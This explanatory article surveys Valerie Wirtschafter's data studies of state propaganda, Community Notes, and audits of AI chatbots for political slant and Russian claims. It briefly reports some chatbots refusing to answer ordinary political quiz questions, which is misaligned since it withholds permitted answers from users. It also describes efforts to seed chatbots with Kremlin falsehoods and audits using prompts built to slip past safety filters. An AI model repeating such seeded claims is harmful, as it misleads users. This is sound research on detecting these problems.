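# Valerie Wirtschafter's Data Studies of State Propaganda, AI Chatbots and Elections

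## Who Valerie Wirtschafter is and what data she works with

Valerie Wirtschafter is a political scientist at the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, DC. She measures how state propaganda and AI-generated content spread online, mostly by counting search results, chatbot answers, fact-checks and posts by government-run outlets. Since 2022 she has published reports tracking Russian and Chinese outlets across search engines, podcasts and social platforms. Since 2024 she has also tried to establish how much AI-generated material appears around elections and wars.

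Wirtschafter earned her first degree, in history and Latin American studies, from Bowdoin College, and worked on Latin America at the Council on Foreign Relations before graduate school. She completed a political science doctorate at UCLA in 2021, with a dissertation on the political effects of crowdsourcing news about violence. In September 2023 she was still a senior data analyst at Brookings. By June 2024 her Brookings CV listed her current post, fellow in Foreign Policy and the Artificial Intelligence and Emerging Technology Initiative. Georgia Tech used the same title in April 2026 when announcing her talk on AI and democracy.

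Valerie Wirtschafter's Brookings staff profile lists two areas of research. The first is democratic resilience and democratic erosion, the gradual weakening of elections, courts and other checks on those in power. The second is AI, technology and the "information space", the platforms, search engines, podcasts and other channels where people get news. Much of her work concerns the Western Hemisphere, and she speaks Spanish and Portuguese.

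Three terms recur in these studies. State media are news outlets that a government funds and editorially controls, such as Russia's RT or China's CGTN. A narrative is a claim or framing that an outlet promotes across many stories. In 2022, for example, Russian outlets repeatedly made the false claim that the United States ran biological weapons laboratories in Ukraine. A data void is a topic on which credible information is scarce, so unreliable sources fill search results and chatbot answers. Election information in a minority language is a likely example.

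Generative AI produces text, images, audio or video from a user's prompt. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on a large language model (LLM), which is trained on large amounts of text to generate language. A deepfake is AI-made or AI-altered audio, image or video that shows a real person saying or doing something they did not. Wirtschafter's January 2024 Brookings report, *The impact of generative AI in a global election year*, gives the example of a robocall that imitated President Joe Biden's voice and discouraged Democrats from voting in the New Hampshire primary. The liar's dividend is the advantage a person gains by dismissing authentic evidence as fake. A person can do this without any AI-generated content, as long as the audience knows such content exists. For example, genuine old clips of Donald Trump have circulated labeled as AI fakes.

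### Working from partial records

Researchers outside the platforms can't see everything that circulates on them, and have long depended on application programming interfaces (APIs), which let a program request a platform's data in bulk. In January 2024, Wirtschafter wrote for Brookings that some platforms had no public API and others had severely limited theirs. Without such data, it is hard to tell whether an influence campaign reaches its intended audience or whether AI makes it more convincing. She argued for laws like the European Union's Digital Services Act that would require platforms to open their data, and wanted think tanks and civil society groups to have access as well as universities.

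The same report discloses that Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, supports Brookings but had no involvement in the report. This matters because the report discusses Meta's content rules and is fairly critical of them. It faults a policy on manipulated media that covered wholly faked video but not audio.

In *When it Comes to Understanding AI's Impact on Elections* (2025), researchers at CSMaP, a New York University center that studies social media and politics, argued that predictions of an AI disaster in the 2024 US election had rested on very little evidence. They also argued that the later verdict that AI had not mattered was just as hasty.

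Wirtschafter's answer is to piece together whatever partial records are public. They differ a good deal in what they can support:

- Platform and search data, such as posts, view counts and the results a search engine returns for a set list of queries, show how much an outlet publishes and how prominently it appears. They cannot show whether anyone believed it.
- A chatbot audit, which puts a fixed set of questions to chatbots and scores the answers, establishes how particular models responded on particular dates. How often real users ask such questions remains unknown.
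- Counts of user notes and fact-checks track what people flagged as false or AI-made, and how that changed over time, but they miss whatever nobody flagged and inherit the flaggers' mistakes.
- Individual cases, like the Biden robocall, prove that someone has used a tactic and can reveal how it worked. They are no guide to how common it is.

Her June 2024 CV lists studies of search engines, podcasts and TikTok but no chatbot audits, which came later.

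### How Community Notes works

Her work on AI-generated content relies on Community Notes more than on any other public record. Community Notes is the program on X (formerly Twitter) in which users write context for posts. A note appears under a post once raters of differing views find it helpful. The program began as a pilot named Birdwatch in January 2021. Notes became visible to everyone in the United States on October 6, 2022, and internationally that December.

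Contributors are volunteers, and they start as raters. Under the rules Twitter described in 2022, an applicant needed a verified phone number, six months on the platform and no recent rule violations. A newcomer's "Rating Impact" score began at zero and rose as they reliably identified which notes other contributors would find helpful or unhelpful. At a score of five, they could start writing notes. Writers whose notes repeatedly ended up as "Not Helpful" could temporarily lose that right.

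A writer can attach a proposed note to any post. Other contributors then rate it as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. The algorithm decides the outcome based on agreement among people who usually disagree, because one political camp could push its own notes through under a simple majority.

It has to infer who those people are, because it has no prior information about raters' beliefs. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, a paper by Twitter's own staff, set out the method. The model predicts the rating that user $u$ gives to note $n$, where 1 means helpful and 0 means unhelpful, as

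$$\hat{r}_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u \cdot f_n$$

Here $\mu$ is the general tendency of raters to call notes helpful, and $i_u$ is the leniency of the individual rater. The product $f_u \cdot f_n$ is positive when the rater and the note are on the same side of a viewpoint scale, and negative when they are on opposite sides. The model learns both positions only from past ratings. The term $i_n$ is the note's helpfulness that leniency and viewpoint don't explain, and it determines whether the note appears. In 2022 a note needed at least five ratings and an $i_n$ of 0.40 or more to appear. A note at −0.08 or below counted as not helpful, and anything in between needed more ratings.

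A made-up example shows why support from one side isn't enough. Suppose the model predicts a rating of 0.5 from a typical rater before accounting for the note, and that raters sit at either +1 or −1 on the viewpoint scale. If raters from both ends call the note helpful, viewpoint explains none of their support and $i_n$ rises to about 0.5, which is enough for the note to be displayed. If the +1 raters find it helpful and the −1 raters do not, viewpoint explains the whole difference and $i_n$ stays at zero. If only +1 raters rate the note, and all of them find it helpful, the model could attribute their support to either the note or their viewpoint. Because it penalizes the intercept terms ($\mu$, $i_u$ and $i_n$) five times as heavily as the viewpoint terms, it attributes five-sixths of the effect to viewpoint, and $i_n$ reaches only about 0.08.

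Wojcik and colleagues checked the inference against a survey of Twitter users who reported their party. Nearly 80% of Democrats found the selected notes helpful, but only about half of Republicans did. Those shares were still higher than under the earlier rule, which required 84% of ratings to be favorable, by about ten percentage points among Republicans and three among Democrats. X has since revised the algorithm but still requires agreement across viewpoints before displaying a note.

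Few notes meet the requirement for display. R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes*, a think-tank study of the 423,915 notes written between September 2025 and March 2026, found that 8.9% of human-written notes were displayed. The figure was 18.0% for notes by AI accounts, which X began admitting as writers in 2025. Human raters judge both kinds. Most of the remaining notes are in the "Needs More Ratings" category, which includes both notes that hardly anyone has rated and notes that have plenty of support from one side only.

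Raters are in short supply relative to the number of notes, and the shortage is growing. From the second half of 2025 to the first half of 2026, the number of submitted notes grew by 59% while ratings per note fell by 35%, according to *Community Notes Across Platforms* (2026). Raters also tend to avoid difficult claims. *The Laziness of the Crowd* (2026) found that posts that are hard to fact-check get as many notes as other posts, but those notes get fewer ratings, especially "helpful" ones. The drop in "not helpful" ratings was not statistically significant, which suggests that people skip such notes more than they object to them.

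*Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) found that 30.2% of the 43,782 notes displayed between November 2022 and July 2024 later disappeared as new ratings came in. *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025) found that having a note published leads contributors to write more of them. The program publishes about a tenth of its notes, so most writers don't get this encouragement, which may keep the number of displayed notes low.

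For researchers, though, the hidden notes are as useful as the visible ones. X publishes the algorithm and the data it runs on, and its staff cannot edit the notes. Anyone can download the text, date, ratings and status of every note in the release, including those that never appeared under a post. The release of October 1, 2026 contains roughly 877,000 notes written that year, going by the figures in *Fact-check?* (2026). The notes record what users found suspicious, and Wirtschafter searches them for AI-related terms to estimate how often AI-generated content comes up.

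*Community Notes* (2025), a study of participation across languages, points out that X does not release the posts that the notes refer to. A researcher who wants to inspect a disputed image or video therefore has to find it separately. The notes are also allegations, and Wirtschafter cautions in Brookings' *Generative AI as a weapon of war in Iran* (2026) that a note mentioning AI does not prove that anyone used it. Some of these notes are probably examples of the liar's dividend, with users calling real footage fake because they dislike what it shows.

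### The 2023 study of Community Notes

Wirtschafter had worked closely with the data before she used it to count AI content. *Future Challenges for Online, Crowdsourced Content Moderation*, a commentary she wrote with Sharanya Majumder, a project assistant at Brookings, appeared in the *Journal of Online Trust and Safety* in September 2023. They collected every note from the start of the pilot to February 24, 2023, about 52,000 notes with 1.3 million ratings, along with the tweets the notes addressed that were still online. For accounts that had received a displayed note, they also collected tweets from the ten days before it and the nine days after. They estimated each of these accounts' politics from the accounts it followed, a standard method that assumes people tend to follow others who share their views.

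About 80% of the nearly 7,000 people who had written notes had never written one that reached "helpful" status, but the share of notes that did reach it rose from 4% to 12.5% after the October 2022 expansion. Before the expansion, accounts that Wirtschafter and Majumder estimated to be liberal received about 50% of displayed notes, and conservative accounts received 24%. Afterwards the gap shrank to about 12 points, or 8 excluding tweets about Elon Musk's takeover of the company. These figures come from the program's first months at full scale and are now out of date. Wirtschafter and Majumder expected more notes to reach a definite verdict as Twitter adjusted the algorithm, but the display rate for human-written notes was nearer 9 or 10% in later counts.

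Wirtschafter and Majumder found little sign that a note changed the behavior of the account it corrected. By mid-March 2023, 30% of the tweets with a displayed note were still online, compared with 29% of those whose notes had stayed hidden, so a public correction apparently did not prompt people to delete their tweets. Engagement with an account's later tweets did not fall either. Accounts gained a median of about 500 followers in the week the note appeared. That gain can't be credited to the note, because notes tend to appear on tweets that are already going viral, and they said they could not separate the two effects.

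*Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026) later reached a similar conclusion about behavior using a closer comparison group. It matched each misleading post that displayed a note to a similar post whose note had stayed hidden. Notes do seem to affect the people who read them, though. Twitter estimated in 2022, from internal data, that users who saw a note were 15 to 35% less likely to like or retweet the post.

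Wirtschafter and Majumder also sorted the 929 surviving tweets with displayed notes by hand, based on what was wrong with them. The most common problem, found in almost one in five, was a doctored or misleading image, video or quote. Much of this was old-fashioned fakery, such as invented quotations and pictures taken out of context. But ChatGPT and image generators like Midjourney had recently made such material cheaper to produce, and Wirtschafter and Majumder doubted that ordinary users could spot it. Wirtschafter returned to the Community Notes data in 2024 and 2026 to see how often users thought they had spotted it.

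## Observing Russian and Chinese state media on search engines, podcasts and social platforms

Between 2022 and 2024, Wirtschafter and her co-authors tracked state media in search results, on Facebook and Twitter, in podcasts, and on TikTok. The studies of search results, Latin America and TikTok use the same public list of state outlets and accounts. The Alliance for Securing Democracy, a research group at the German Marshall Fund, maintains the list for its Hamilton 2.0 dashboard, which tracks officials and state outlets from Russia, China and Iran. The list makes it practical to classify tens of thousands of results or posts, but an outlet missing from it counts as independent even if a state funds it.

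The counts show that the material was available and, on social platforms, that people viewed or reacted to it. They provide much less evidence that speakers took claims from Moscow or Beijing, and almost none that audiences came to believe those claims.

### Chinese state media in search results

In *Winning the Web*, Brandt, Schafer and colleagues (2022) recorded the top search results for 12 queries every day from November 1, 2021 to February 28, 2022. Wirtschafter was one of the five authors, along with Jessica Brandt, then policy director of the AI initiative at Brookings, and Bret Schafer of the Alliance. Seven queries concerned Xinjiang, the region where China has interned Uyghurs en masse, and five concerned the origins of COVID-19. The team searched in incognito mode to limit personalized results.

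Of 70,042 results, 11,191 (16%) came from Chinese state media. The share was 25% on both Google News and YouTube and 18% on Bing News, but 8% on Google's ordinary web search and 5% on Bing's.

The average depends a good deal on the choice of queries. "Xinjiang debunked" and "Xinjiang terrorism", phrases that Chinese accounts promoted on social media, produced 45% of all the state media results. The results for the plain word "Xinjiang" are more informative, since anyone might search for it. For that query, state media appeared among the top results on 118 of 120 days on YouTube and on 106 days in news searches, but never in ordinary web search. "Uyghur" returned only 13 state media results in four months.

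The COVID-19 queries returned state media about 8% of the time, compared with 22% for the Xinjiang queries. Brandt and colleagues suggest that reputable outlets covered the pandemic more heavily and that platforms moderated it more closely, but they call this speculation. One exception was "Fort Detrick", the US Army base in Maryland that Chinese outlets baselessly linked to the outbreak. On YouTube, a state outlet was the top result for that query on 102 of 120 days.

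News searches favor recent material, which helps outlets that publish constantly. Chinese state media publish on Xinjiang every day, while Western media and think tanks do not, as Schafer pointed out in a Wall Street Journal article excerpted in the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *China excels in Google rankings on Xinjiang and Covid-19 searches*. Web search was more vulnerable to state media on obscure phrases. "EVALI virologist", which draws on a theory tying vaping injuries to American virus research, was effectively a data void and returned state media on 111 days.

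The 16% is probably an undercount. Nineteen outlets that are not officially Chinese republished state articles word for word, and including them would add nearly 10% to the total. One such article, in the English-language *Helsinki Times*, appeared in web results for "Xinjiang debunked" on 119 days. Counting 16 YouTube influencers with ties to Beijing would raise the YouTube total by 27%. The team could not tell whether Chinese outlets deliberately targeted these searches or ranked well because they publish so much. They also had no data on what users clicked.

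### Russian outlets in Latin America before and after the invasion

*Working the Western Hemisphere* (Brandt and Wirtschafter, 2022) compares Russian media posts from before and after the invasion of Ukraine on February 24, 2022. It uses 178,354 posts from the four months on either side of the invasion, drawn from 36 Twitter accounts and 23 Facebook pages aimed at Latin America. Brandt and Wirtschafter identified posts about the war with a dictionary of 173 terms in Spanish, Portuguese and English. An early version of the dictionary matched "asesinato", Spanish for murder, as a mention of NATO because the word contains those four letters. After fixing errors like this, they checked 500 flagged posts by hand and found that 36, or 7.2%, were not about the war.

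Ukraine's share of the posts rose from about 10% before the invasion to roughly half in the first week and 30% in later months. The Facebook pages drew about 118,000 reactions, comments and shares a day before the invasion and averaged 58% of that afterwards. Engagement on Twitter more than doubled from about 41,000 a day.

Facebook had begun demoting Russian state media worldwide after the invasion and barred them from advertising. Twitter had already stopped recommending these outlets in 2020. After the invasion, it also began labeling tweets that linked to their websites and, in April 2022, stopped recommending Russian government accounts.

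Brandt and Wirtschafter attribute much of the difference to Facebook's demotion, but acknowledge other possible explanations. Their figures show that part of the decline came from less posting. RT en Español, RT's Spanish-language service, cut its new Facebook posts by 42% after the invasion. Across all the pages, total engagement fell by 42%, while engagement per post fell by a smaller amount, more than 20%.

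The government pages provide better evidence that demotion worked, because Facebook's measures did not cover them and engagement with them rose while engagement with state media pages fell. But the government pages accounted for only 6.4% of the Facebook posts, and people may have followed embassies more closely because of the war.

About 90% of engagement was positive, such as likes and shares, which Brandt and Wirtschafter read as support for the posts. But that figure reflects only the people who chose to react, who are unlikely to be typical. Polls that Brandt and Wirtschafter cite from the same year found mostly negative views of Russia in Latin America. In many countries, majorities thought the United States, the European Union and NATO had done too little to help Ukraine. Russian posts could evidently attract a lot of engagement in a region that still viewed Russia unfavorably, although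 these findings don't show what opinion would have been without the posts.

The Russian accounts also retweeted accounts outside the sample. Seven of the 15 outside accounts they retweeted most belonged to independent Spanish-language journalists. These retweets are not evidence that the journalists got their views from Moscow.

### Matching narratives in podcast transcripts

That distinction matters even more for podcasts, where hosts can talk for hours without saying where an idea came from. Brandt, Schafer and colleagues (2023), in *Echoes Across the Airwaves*, a team that again included Wirtschafter, looked for four Kremlin narratives on popular US political shows. These were that Ukraine is full of Nazis, that it has bioweapons facilities backed by Washington, that the United States blew up the Nord Stream 2 gas pipeline, and that the massacre of civilians in Bucha was a false flag operation.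 The team went from audio to a finding in four steps:

1. They took series from a Brookings database built on Apple's Top 100 podcast lists and Apple's recommendations. They kept episodes from the first year of the war that had "Ukraine" in the title or description and were still online in March 2023, which left 1,885.
2. They transcribed the audio with Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition system.
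3. They searched the transcripts for keywords tied to each narrative, which they had picked out using the Hamilton dashboard. The bioweapons list was "biolab", "bioagent", "biological weapon", "bioweapon", "laborator" and "toxin".
4. Two coders reviewed every match to judge what the speaker was doing with the claim.

The fourth step is essential because keywords only identify the topic. A plain text search for the stem "laborator" would match "laboratory" and "laboratories", but also "collaborator", which is likely to appear in a discussion of occupied territory.

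Even among relevant keyword matches, one podcast host may encourage a suspicion that another rejects, as happened with the claim about bioweapons labs in Ukraine. On March 9, 2022, Jack Posobiec discussed Senate testimony from the day before, in which Victoria Nuland, a senior State Department official, had said that Ukraine has "biological research facilities". He encouraged suspicion by emphasizing that she had not answered yes or no to a question about chemical or biological weapons. Six days later, Ben Shapiro told listeners that Ukraine had no American-backed labs developing bioweapons and described the idea as a Russian accusation.

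The main finding of Brookings' *Echoes across the airwaves*, based on coders' judgments, was that between 4% and 7% of episodes, or roughly 75 to 130, tacitly or explicitly endorsed the narratives. The others refuted or doubted them, or mentioned them without comment. This was true of shows on the left and the right. Hosts often discussed Bucha, but almost always to condemn the killings.

Two earlier Brookings counts look far more alarming. In *Popular podcasters spread Russian disinformation about Ukraine biolabs* (March 2022), 27 of 30 episodes supported the bioweapons claim. In *U.S. podcasters spread Kremlin narratives on Nord Stream sabotage* (October 2022), 7 of 18 episodes fully blamed the United States for the explosions and only 4 tried to refute the theory. The main difference is that both counts covered only episodes that raised the claim, and the March team selected its episodes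 by looking for bioweapons or biolabs in the description. The 1,885 episodes include any that dealt with Ukraine, whether or not one of the narratives came up.

Missing episodes may also have lowered the later figure. Some podcasters had deleted theirs, and Charlie Kirk, who covered the bioweapons claim five times in ten days in March 2022, kept only his latest 100 episodes in his feed, so most of his shows from that year are missing. The percentage counts every episode equally, however many people listened. It also covers only the first year of the war, and the Kyiv Independent has since reported that misleading narratives about Ukraine gained momentum in right-leaning American alternative media.

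Even a clear endorsement doesn't show that the speaker got the claim from Moscow. The bioweapons theory first appeared on a fringe American message board. Russian accounts and American commentators picked it up, and Tucker Carlson then promoted it on Fox News. A podcaster repeating it in mid-March 2022 could have heard it from any of them, or drawn the wrong conclusion from Nuland's testimony.

Of the 18 episodes that discussed American responsibility for the Nord Stream explosions, 16 aired after Carlson had blamed Washington. This timing is consistent with hosts following his lead, but they may all have been reacting to the same news. Brookings also describes a feedback loop in which American commentators adapt a Russian talking point to a domestic argument and Russian outlets then reuse the new version.

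Brandt and colleagues therefore say that the overlap is not evidence of coordination. To establish copying, researchers would need more specific evidence, such as a distinctive error that appeared first in Russian media or a record of contact between the speaker and a Russian outlet.

### Growth on TikTok

*Tracing the rise of Russian state media on TikTok*, which Wirtschafter wrote for Brookings in spring 2024, covers 70 accounts from January 2022 to March 24, 2024. Russian outlets were still fairly new to the platform. She looked up outlets from the Hamilton list, then searched the accounts they followed for other profiles with TikTok's "Russia state-controlled media" label. The second step misses accounts that TikTok had failed to label. A year earlier, according to Fortune (2023), the Alliance had identified nearly 80 Russian state-linked accounts on TikTok, more than a third of them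 unlabeled.

The number of accounts that posted fell from 57 in 2022 to 46 in early 2024, but those that remained posted more often, averaging two or three posts a day in 2023 and four or five in early 2024. Total engagement, which here includes views, rose from about 3 million a day in 2022 to 6 million in 2023 and 13 million in early 2024. Engagement per post did not increase overall, so total engagement grew because the accounts posted more.

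Wirtschafter's Brookings profile describes the finding as growth in both Spanish and English, but the study's language figures are mostly about popularity. Of the 30 TikTok posts about US politics with the most engagement, 22 were in Spanish. RT en Español alone posted nearly 3,000 times in 2023.

The average TikTok post drew around 100,000 engagements, 20 times as many as the average post on X. Most of these were views, which platforms count differently, but even without views, TikTok posts drew 13 times as many engagements. The totals don't include viewers' locations. Spanish-language posts reach Latin America and Spain as well as the United States, and only 5% of the accounts' TikTok posts in 2024 touched on US politics.

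Wirtschafter warned that this reach might not affect voters' preferences. She pointed to research on Russian posts on Twitter in 2016, which found that exposure was highly concentrated and did not meaningfully change beliefs. She left open the possibility that such content makes people more willing to act on views they already hold. Engagement counts cannot be used to test either effect, because that requires comparing people who saw the posts with similar people who did not.

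### Restrictions since 2022 and what still gets through

These figures describe the platforms as they were at the time. In early 2022, Google removed Russian state-funded publishers from Google News, and YouTube blocked their channels worldwide. Many of that year's measures did not cover Chinese outlets, although Microsoft later said it would consider labeling state-sponsored content in search results, according to Firstpost's *How China manipulates search engines to spread propaganda, weaken democratic rivals*. In September 2024, Meta announced a worldwide ban on RT.

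Sanctions now drive much of the blocking in the European Union. Telegram announced on December 30, 2024, that it was blocking some Russian state outlets there, but Science Feedback's *Telegram takes unprecedented step in blocking Russian media channels* called enforcement incomplete. The disinformation researcher Iryna Subota later checked 27 sanctioned outlets and found that only 16 had even one blocked Telegram channel, though a single outlet can run dozens.

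InternetUA's *Telegram та дзеркальні сайти* (2026), which reports her results, also gives recent evidence of Russian state media's reach. In February 2026 the German newsroom Correctiv found more than 20 mirror sites of RT's German service that appeared in ordinary searches and that the largest internet providers had not blocked. In June a new RT account on X got about 6 million views in five days. InternetUA cautions that such numbers are evidence that the content is still available, not that it changes anyone's mind.

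Authorities have been trying to close these gaps. In February, Duchêne's *France orders ISPs to block Russian media sites in propaganda crackdown* (2026) reported that the French media regulator Arcom had told internet providers to block 35 Russian sites. In July the EU's top court ruled that the ban on RT covers any openly accessible website (RFE/RL, *Суд ЕС*). On November 30 Arcom ordered Meta, Telegram and X to block the accounts of 54 sanctioned media sites (Le Monde, *France orders Meta, Telegram, X to block Russian media accounts*, 2026). The order applies only in France (Satellifacts, *Arcom : mise en demeure de Meta, Telegram et X*, 2026). On December 6 RT (2026) reported that Telegram had blocked the channels of RT France and RT's editor-in-chief in France.

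RT is expanding elsewhere and launched an Indian television channel in December 2025. Its material still reaches French audiences through republishing and proxy sites, according to *How Russian Propaganda Learned to Look French* by UNITED24 Media, an outlet backed by the Ukrainian government. Search engines and chatbots can pass on that material, but a count of official accounts would miss it, just as the search study's main count missed the *Helsinki Times*.

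## Testing chatbots for state narratives and political slant

A chatbot writes a single answer from many sources, which the reader may never open, whereas a list of search results at least shows when a link leads to RT. In her 2026 Brookings article on the Iran war, Wirtschafter described the chatbots built into search results and social platforms as "new layers in the information ecosystem". She argued that people increasingly turn to them first, although the chatbots may still struggle to keep up with events as they happen. Her example was Grok, X's chatbot, which flagged videos of Israeli Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu as deepfakes during the war, causing confusion and feeding rumors about where he was.

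Chatbots often do much better with fresh news than in that one episode. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) asked six chatbots 2,100 questions based on same-day BBC reporting over two weeks in February. The best systems got more than 90% right when they could choose from a list of answers, but their accuracy fell by 11 to 13% without one. Every question had a BBC story behind it, though, whereas Grok may have had no reliable report to look up when it judged the Netanyahu videos.

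A chatbot could distort the news because its owner has tuned it toward a political position, or because it has picked up a government's claims from the text it was trained on or the pages it looks up. A Brookings study from late 2025 dealt with the first problem, and several outside groups have tested for the second.

### Political quizzes for seven chatbots

Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* tested whether chatbots had shifted to the right as politics changed in Washington. Companies had a motive to shift them because the Trump administration had ordered federal agencies to buy only models that showed "ideological neutrality", and its definition of bias included concepts such as systemic racism.

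The team tested five mainstream chatbots (ChatGPT, Claude, Llama, Gemini and Grok) and two that conservative social networks had built as alternatives, Gab's Arya and Truth Social's Truth Search. It gave each chatbot two quizzes meant for people. The Political Compass Test has 62 statements to agree or disagree with and places the respondent on an economic and a social scale. Pew Research's Political Typology Quiz has 16 questions and sorts people into groups that run from "progressive left" to "faith and flag conservative".

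The researchers asked every question in a new chat, so that earlier answers could not influence later ones, and collected three answers to each. They copied their prompts from a 2024 analysis by David Rozado, which let them compare their results with his. When a chatbot declined to choose an option, they repeated the instruction to pick one, up to five times. Most chatbots chose an option after one or two reminders.

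They then entered the most common of the three answers into the quiz, or the median if all three differed. This hides how much a chatbot's answers vary. A chatbot that answered "strongly disagree", "agree" and "strongly agree" to the same statement would be recorded as "agree".

Arya scored as the most conservative model on both scales of the Political Compass Test and as a "faith and flag conservative" on Pew's quiz, but its answers varied on 42.5% of the questions. Brookings gives that share for 80 questions, which makes 34, although the two quizzes have only 78 in total. Using 78 would raise the share only slightly, to 43.6%. Arya also garbled the answer options, turning "Strongly agree" into "agreeStrongly".

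Among the mainstream chatbots, the team found evidence of a move to the right only in Grok. The others still leaned left when they answered, as they had in earlier research. But Gemini consistently refused to answer, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released during the study, refused far more often than the version before it. When Sonnet 4.5 did pick an option, it sometimes described the choice as arbitrary and made only because the researchers insisted. The finding of no change outside Grok is therefore based mostly on ChatGPT, Llama and the older Claude Sonnet 4.

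Grok's score on the Political Compass Test had moved noticeably to the right since earlier testing. The New York Times had also found that the July 2025 version's answers were further to the right than the May version's on more than half of the newspaper's questions. Brookings thinks the most likely cause is fine-tuning, the extra training that adjusts a model's answers. In July, a user asked Grok to name the biggest threat to Western civilization, and it answered "misinformation and disinformation". Elon Musk called the response idiotic and promised to fix it. The version he released the next day named low birth rates.

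Pew's quiz nevertheless placed Grok on the left, as an "establishment liberal". Both results could be accurate, because a model can move right without reaching the center. Still, a team using only Pew's quiz would have grouped Grok with the other liberal chatbots, while one using only the Political Compass Test would have reported a conservative turn. Retraining a model on a few conspicuous answers may also leave its answers to other questions unchanged. Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026) tested 33 models in *Political Alignment in Large Language Models* and similarly concluded that a single left-right scale is not enough to describe a chatbot's politics.

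The quizzes also differ from ordinary use. Brookings concedes that they oversimplify political beliefs and miss how chatbots behave in long conversations, and OpenAI has objected that people rarely use chatbots this way. OpenAI and Anthropic have built their own tests of political bias, but Brookings found too little detail in them for outsiders to judge whether they measure the same thing. Brookings wants a shared standard that third parties can apply. Newer versions have since replaced the mainstream models in the study, so its scores from late 2025 are of little use for judging the chatbots people use now.

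Truth Social's Truth Search runs on Perplexity, an AI search service, and cited only a handful of outlets, all conservative. When asked whether public money should support independent broadcasters, it cited one article on the subject and others on topics like Trump's appearance at the United Nations. But it scored as liberal on both scales of the Political Compass Test and as "outsider left" on Pew's quiz, so Truth Social's changes to the sources apparently did not change the answers.

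### Russian claims in chatbot answers

The same gap between sources and answers complicates any audit for state propaganda. A chatbot can cite RT while rejecting its claim, or repeat the claim without citing a source. It can also describe a government too favorably without saying anything false. Published audits have measured different outcomes, so their headline figures differ more than they otherwise would.

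The best-known figure comes from NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites and tracks false claims. In March 2025 it reported that ten leading chatbots repeated falsehoods from the Pravda network about a third of the time. The network is a large group of Kremlin-linked websites that translate and republish pro-Kremlin material. According to Riddle, the chatbots repeated a false claim in 34% of answers, debunked it in 48% and declined to answer in 18%. Only 56 of the 450 answers linked to a Pravda site. Even if all 56 repeated a false claim, nearly two-thirds of the answers that repeated one had no Pravda link.

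A month later, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) ran the test reported in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* and got a far lower number. They put 13 prompts to ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2 from Manchester and from Bern, using four separate instances of each chatbot in each city. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported the false claim and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site. Gemini supported false claims in 13.5% of its answers, which works out to 14 of the 21 such answers.

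Of the 34 answers that cited Pravda, only four used the link to back up a false claim. About two-thirds of the other 30 warned that the claim was unverified or tied it to known disinformation campaigns. The rest presented the Pravda site as one source among "conflicting reports", which may lead readers to think the facts are in dispute.

Five of the 13 prompts came from NewsGuard's own report, so different questions can explain only part of the gap between a third and 5%. NewsGuard also tested more chatbots. Alyukov and colleagues accuse it of counting answers that flagged a claim as disinformation together with answers that repeated it, and of using obscure prompts designed to get around safety filters. NewsGuard did not publish its full set of prompts or its coding rules, so outsiders cannot rescore the answers. The 5% figure is limited because it covers only 13 claims, though asking each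 question 32 times does show how stable the answers are.

In October 2025 the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a research group that studies extremism and disinformation, published a third figure in *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025). ISD asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek about five topics related to the war in Ukraine, in five languages. It counted only citations, and 18% of the 300 answers cited a source that ISD attributes to the Russian state.

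ISD asked about each topic in three ways. On military recruitment, the neutral question was whether Ukraine was having trouble finding soldiers. The "biased" question was when Ukraine would surrender, on the assumption that it had recruitment problems. For the "malicious" version, ISD posed as a journalist and asked for examples of men being grabbed off the street and conscripted. Across all topics, Russian state sources appeared in 11% of answers to neutral questions, 18% for biased ones and 24% for malicious ones. The rise is unsurprising, since someone who asks for evidence for a Russian talking point will often get it from Russian outlets. The 11% figure better indicates what a person without an agenda might see.

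Some of these citations may be legitimate. ISD's definition includes official government channels, and in one case Gemini cited a Russian Foreign Ministry report. ISD left out pro-Russian influencers, whose posts Grok often quoted. In response to Italian, Spanish and German prompts, ChatGPT cited an RT article that an obscure Azerbaijani site had reposted, a case that closely resembles the *Helsinki Times* problem in the search study. ChatGPT listed the article alongside verified sources on alleged Ukrainian war crimes, and readers had little reason to suspect where it came from.

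Nilsson-Julien (2026), in *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet*, reported in July that researchers were still finding citations of this kind in mainstream chatbots, including Gemini.

### Deliberate seeding or data voids

NewsGuard interpreted its result as a sign of "LLM grooming", the practice of flooding the web with false claims so that chatbots will pick them up. A developer might collect a planted article among the billions of pages used for training, in which case it could affect the model's answers long afterwards, or the chatbot's search tool might find it when a user asks a question.

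*Russian propaganda infects AI chatbots*, published by the Washington think tank CEPA, treats the seeding of chatbots with Russian propaganda as deliberate and calls it a cheap way for Russia to spread its claims. An article in Lawfare argues that the falsehoods AI systems absorb and repeat are a greater threat than those people use AI to create.

Alyukov and colleagues think data voids explain the results better than seeding does. They reason that if seeding had worked broadly, Pravda links would have turned up for all kinds of prompts. Instead, 14 of the 34 links came from NewsGuard's highly specific prompts and 20 from equally specific ones that the researchers had modeled on Pravda stories, such as claims about biological laboratories in Ukraine and Armenia. None came from the three prompts about prominent claims that reputable media had already debunked. By their account, a user would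 see Pravda links only after asking a very precise question about a poorly covered subject, and only if the chatbot's safeguards also failed.

This is good evidence about where Pravda material gets into chatbots' answers, but much weaker evidence about what its publishers intend. Someone trying to influence chatbots would be most likely to succeed on subjects that nobody else covers, so deliberate seeding and data voids could produce the same pattern. Alyukov and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but consider it unlikely, because the Pravda sites translate pro-Kremlin material indiscriminately, whether or not Western media have covered the subject. They reason that a campaign aimed at data voids would presumably be more selective. But publishing indiscriminately would also fill some voids, whether or not anyone had aimed at them.

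Maristany de las Casas found only two Pravda links in ISD's whole sample, which is evidence against the network having a wide reach through chatbots. He concluded that outsiders have too little data to tell whether grooming is happening on a large scale. *Russia, China and Iran Harness AI for US Midterm Disinformation* (Drozdiak, 2026) describes a concern that foreign governments could groom chatbots before the November elections, but cites no confirmed operation.

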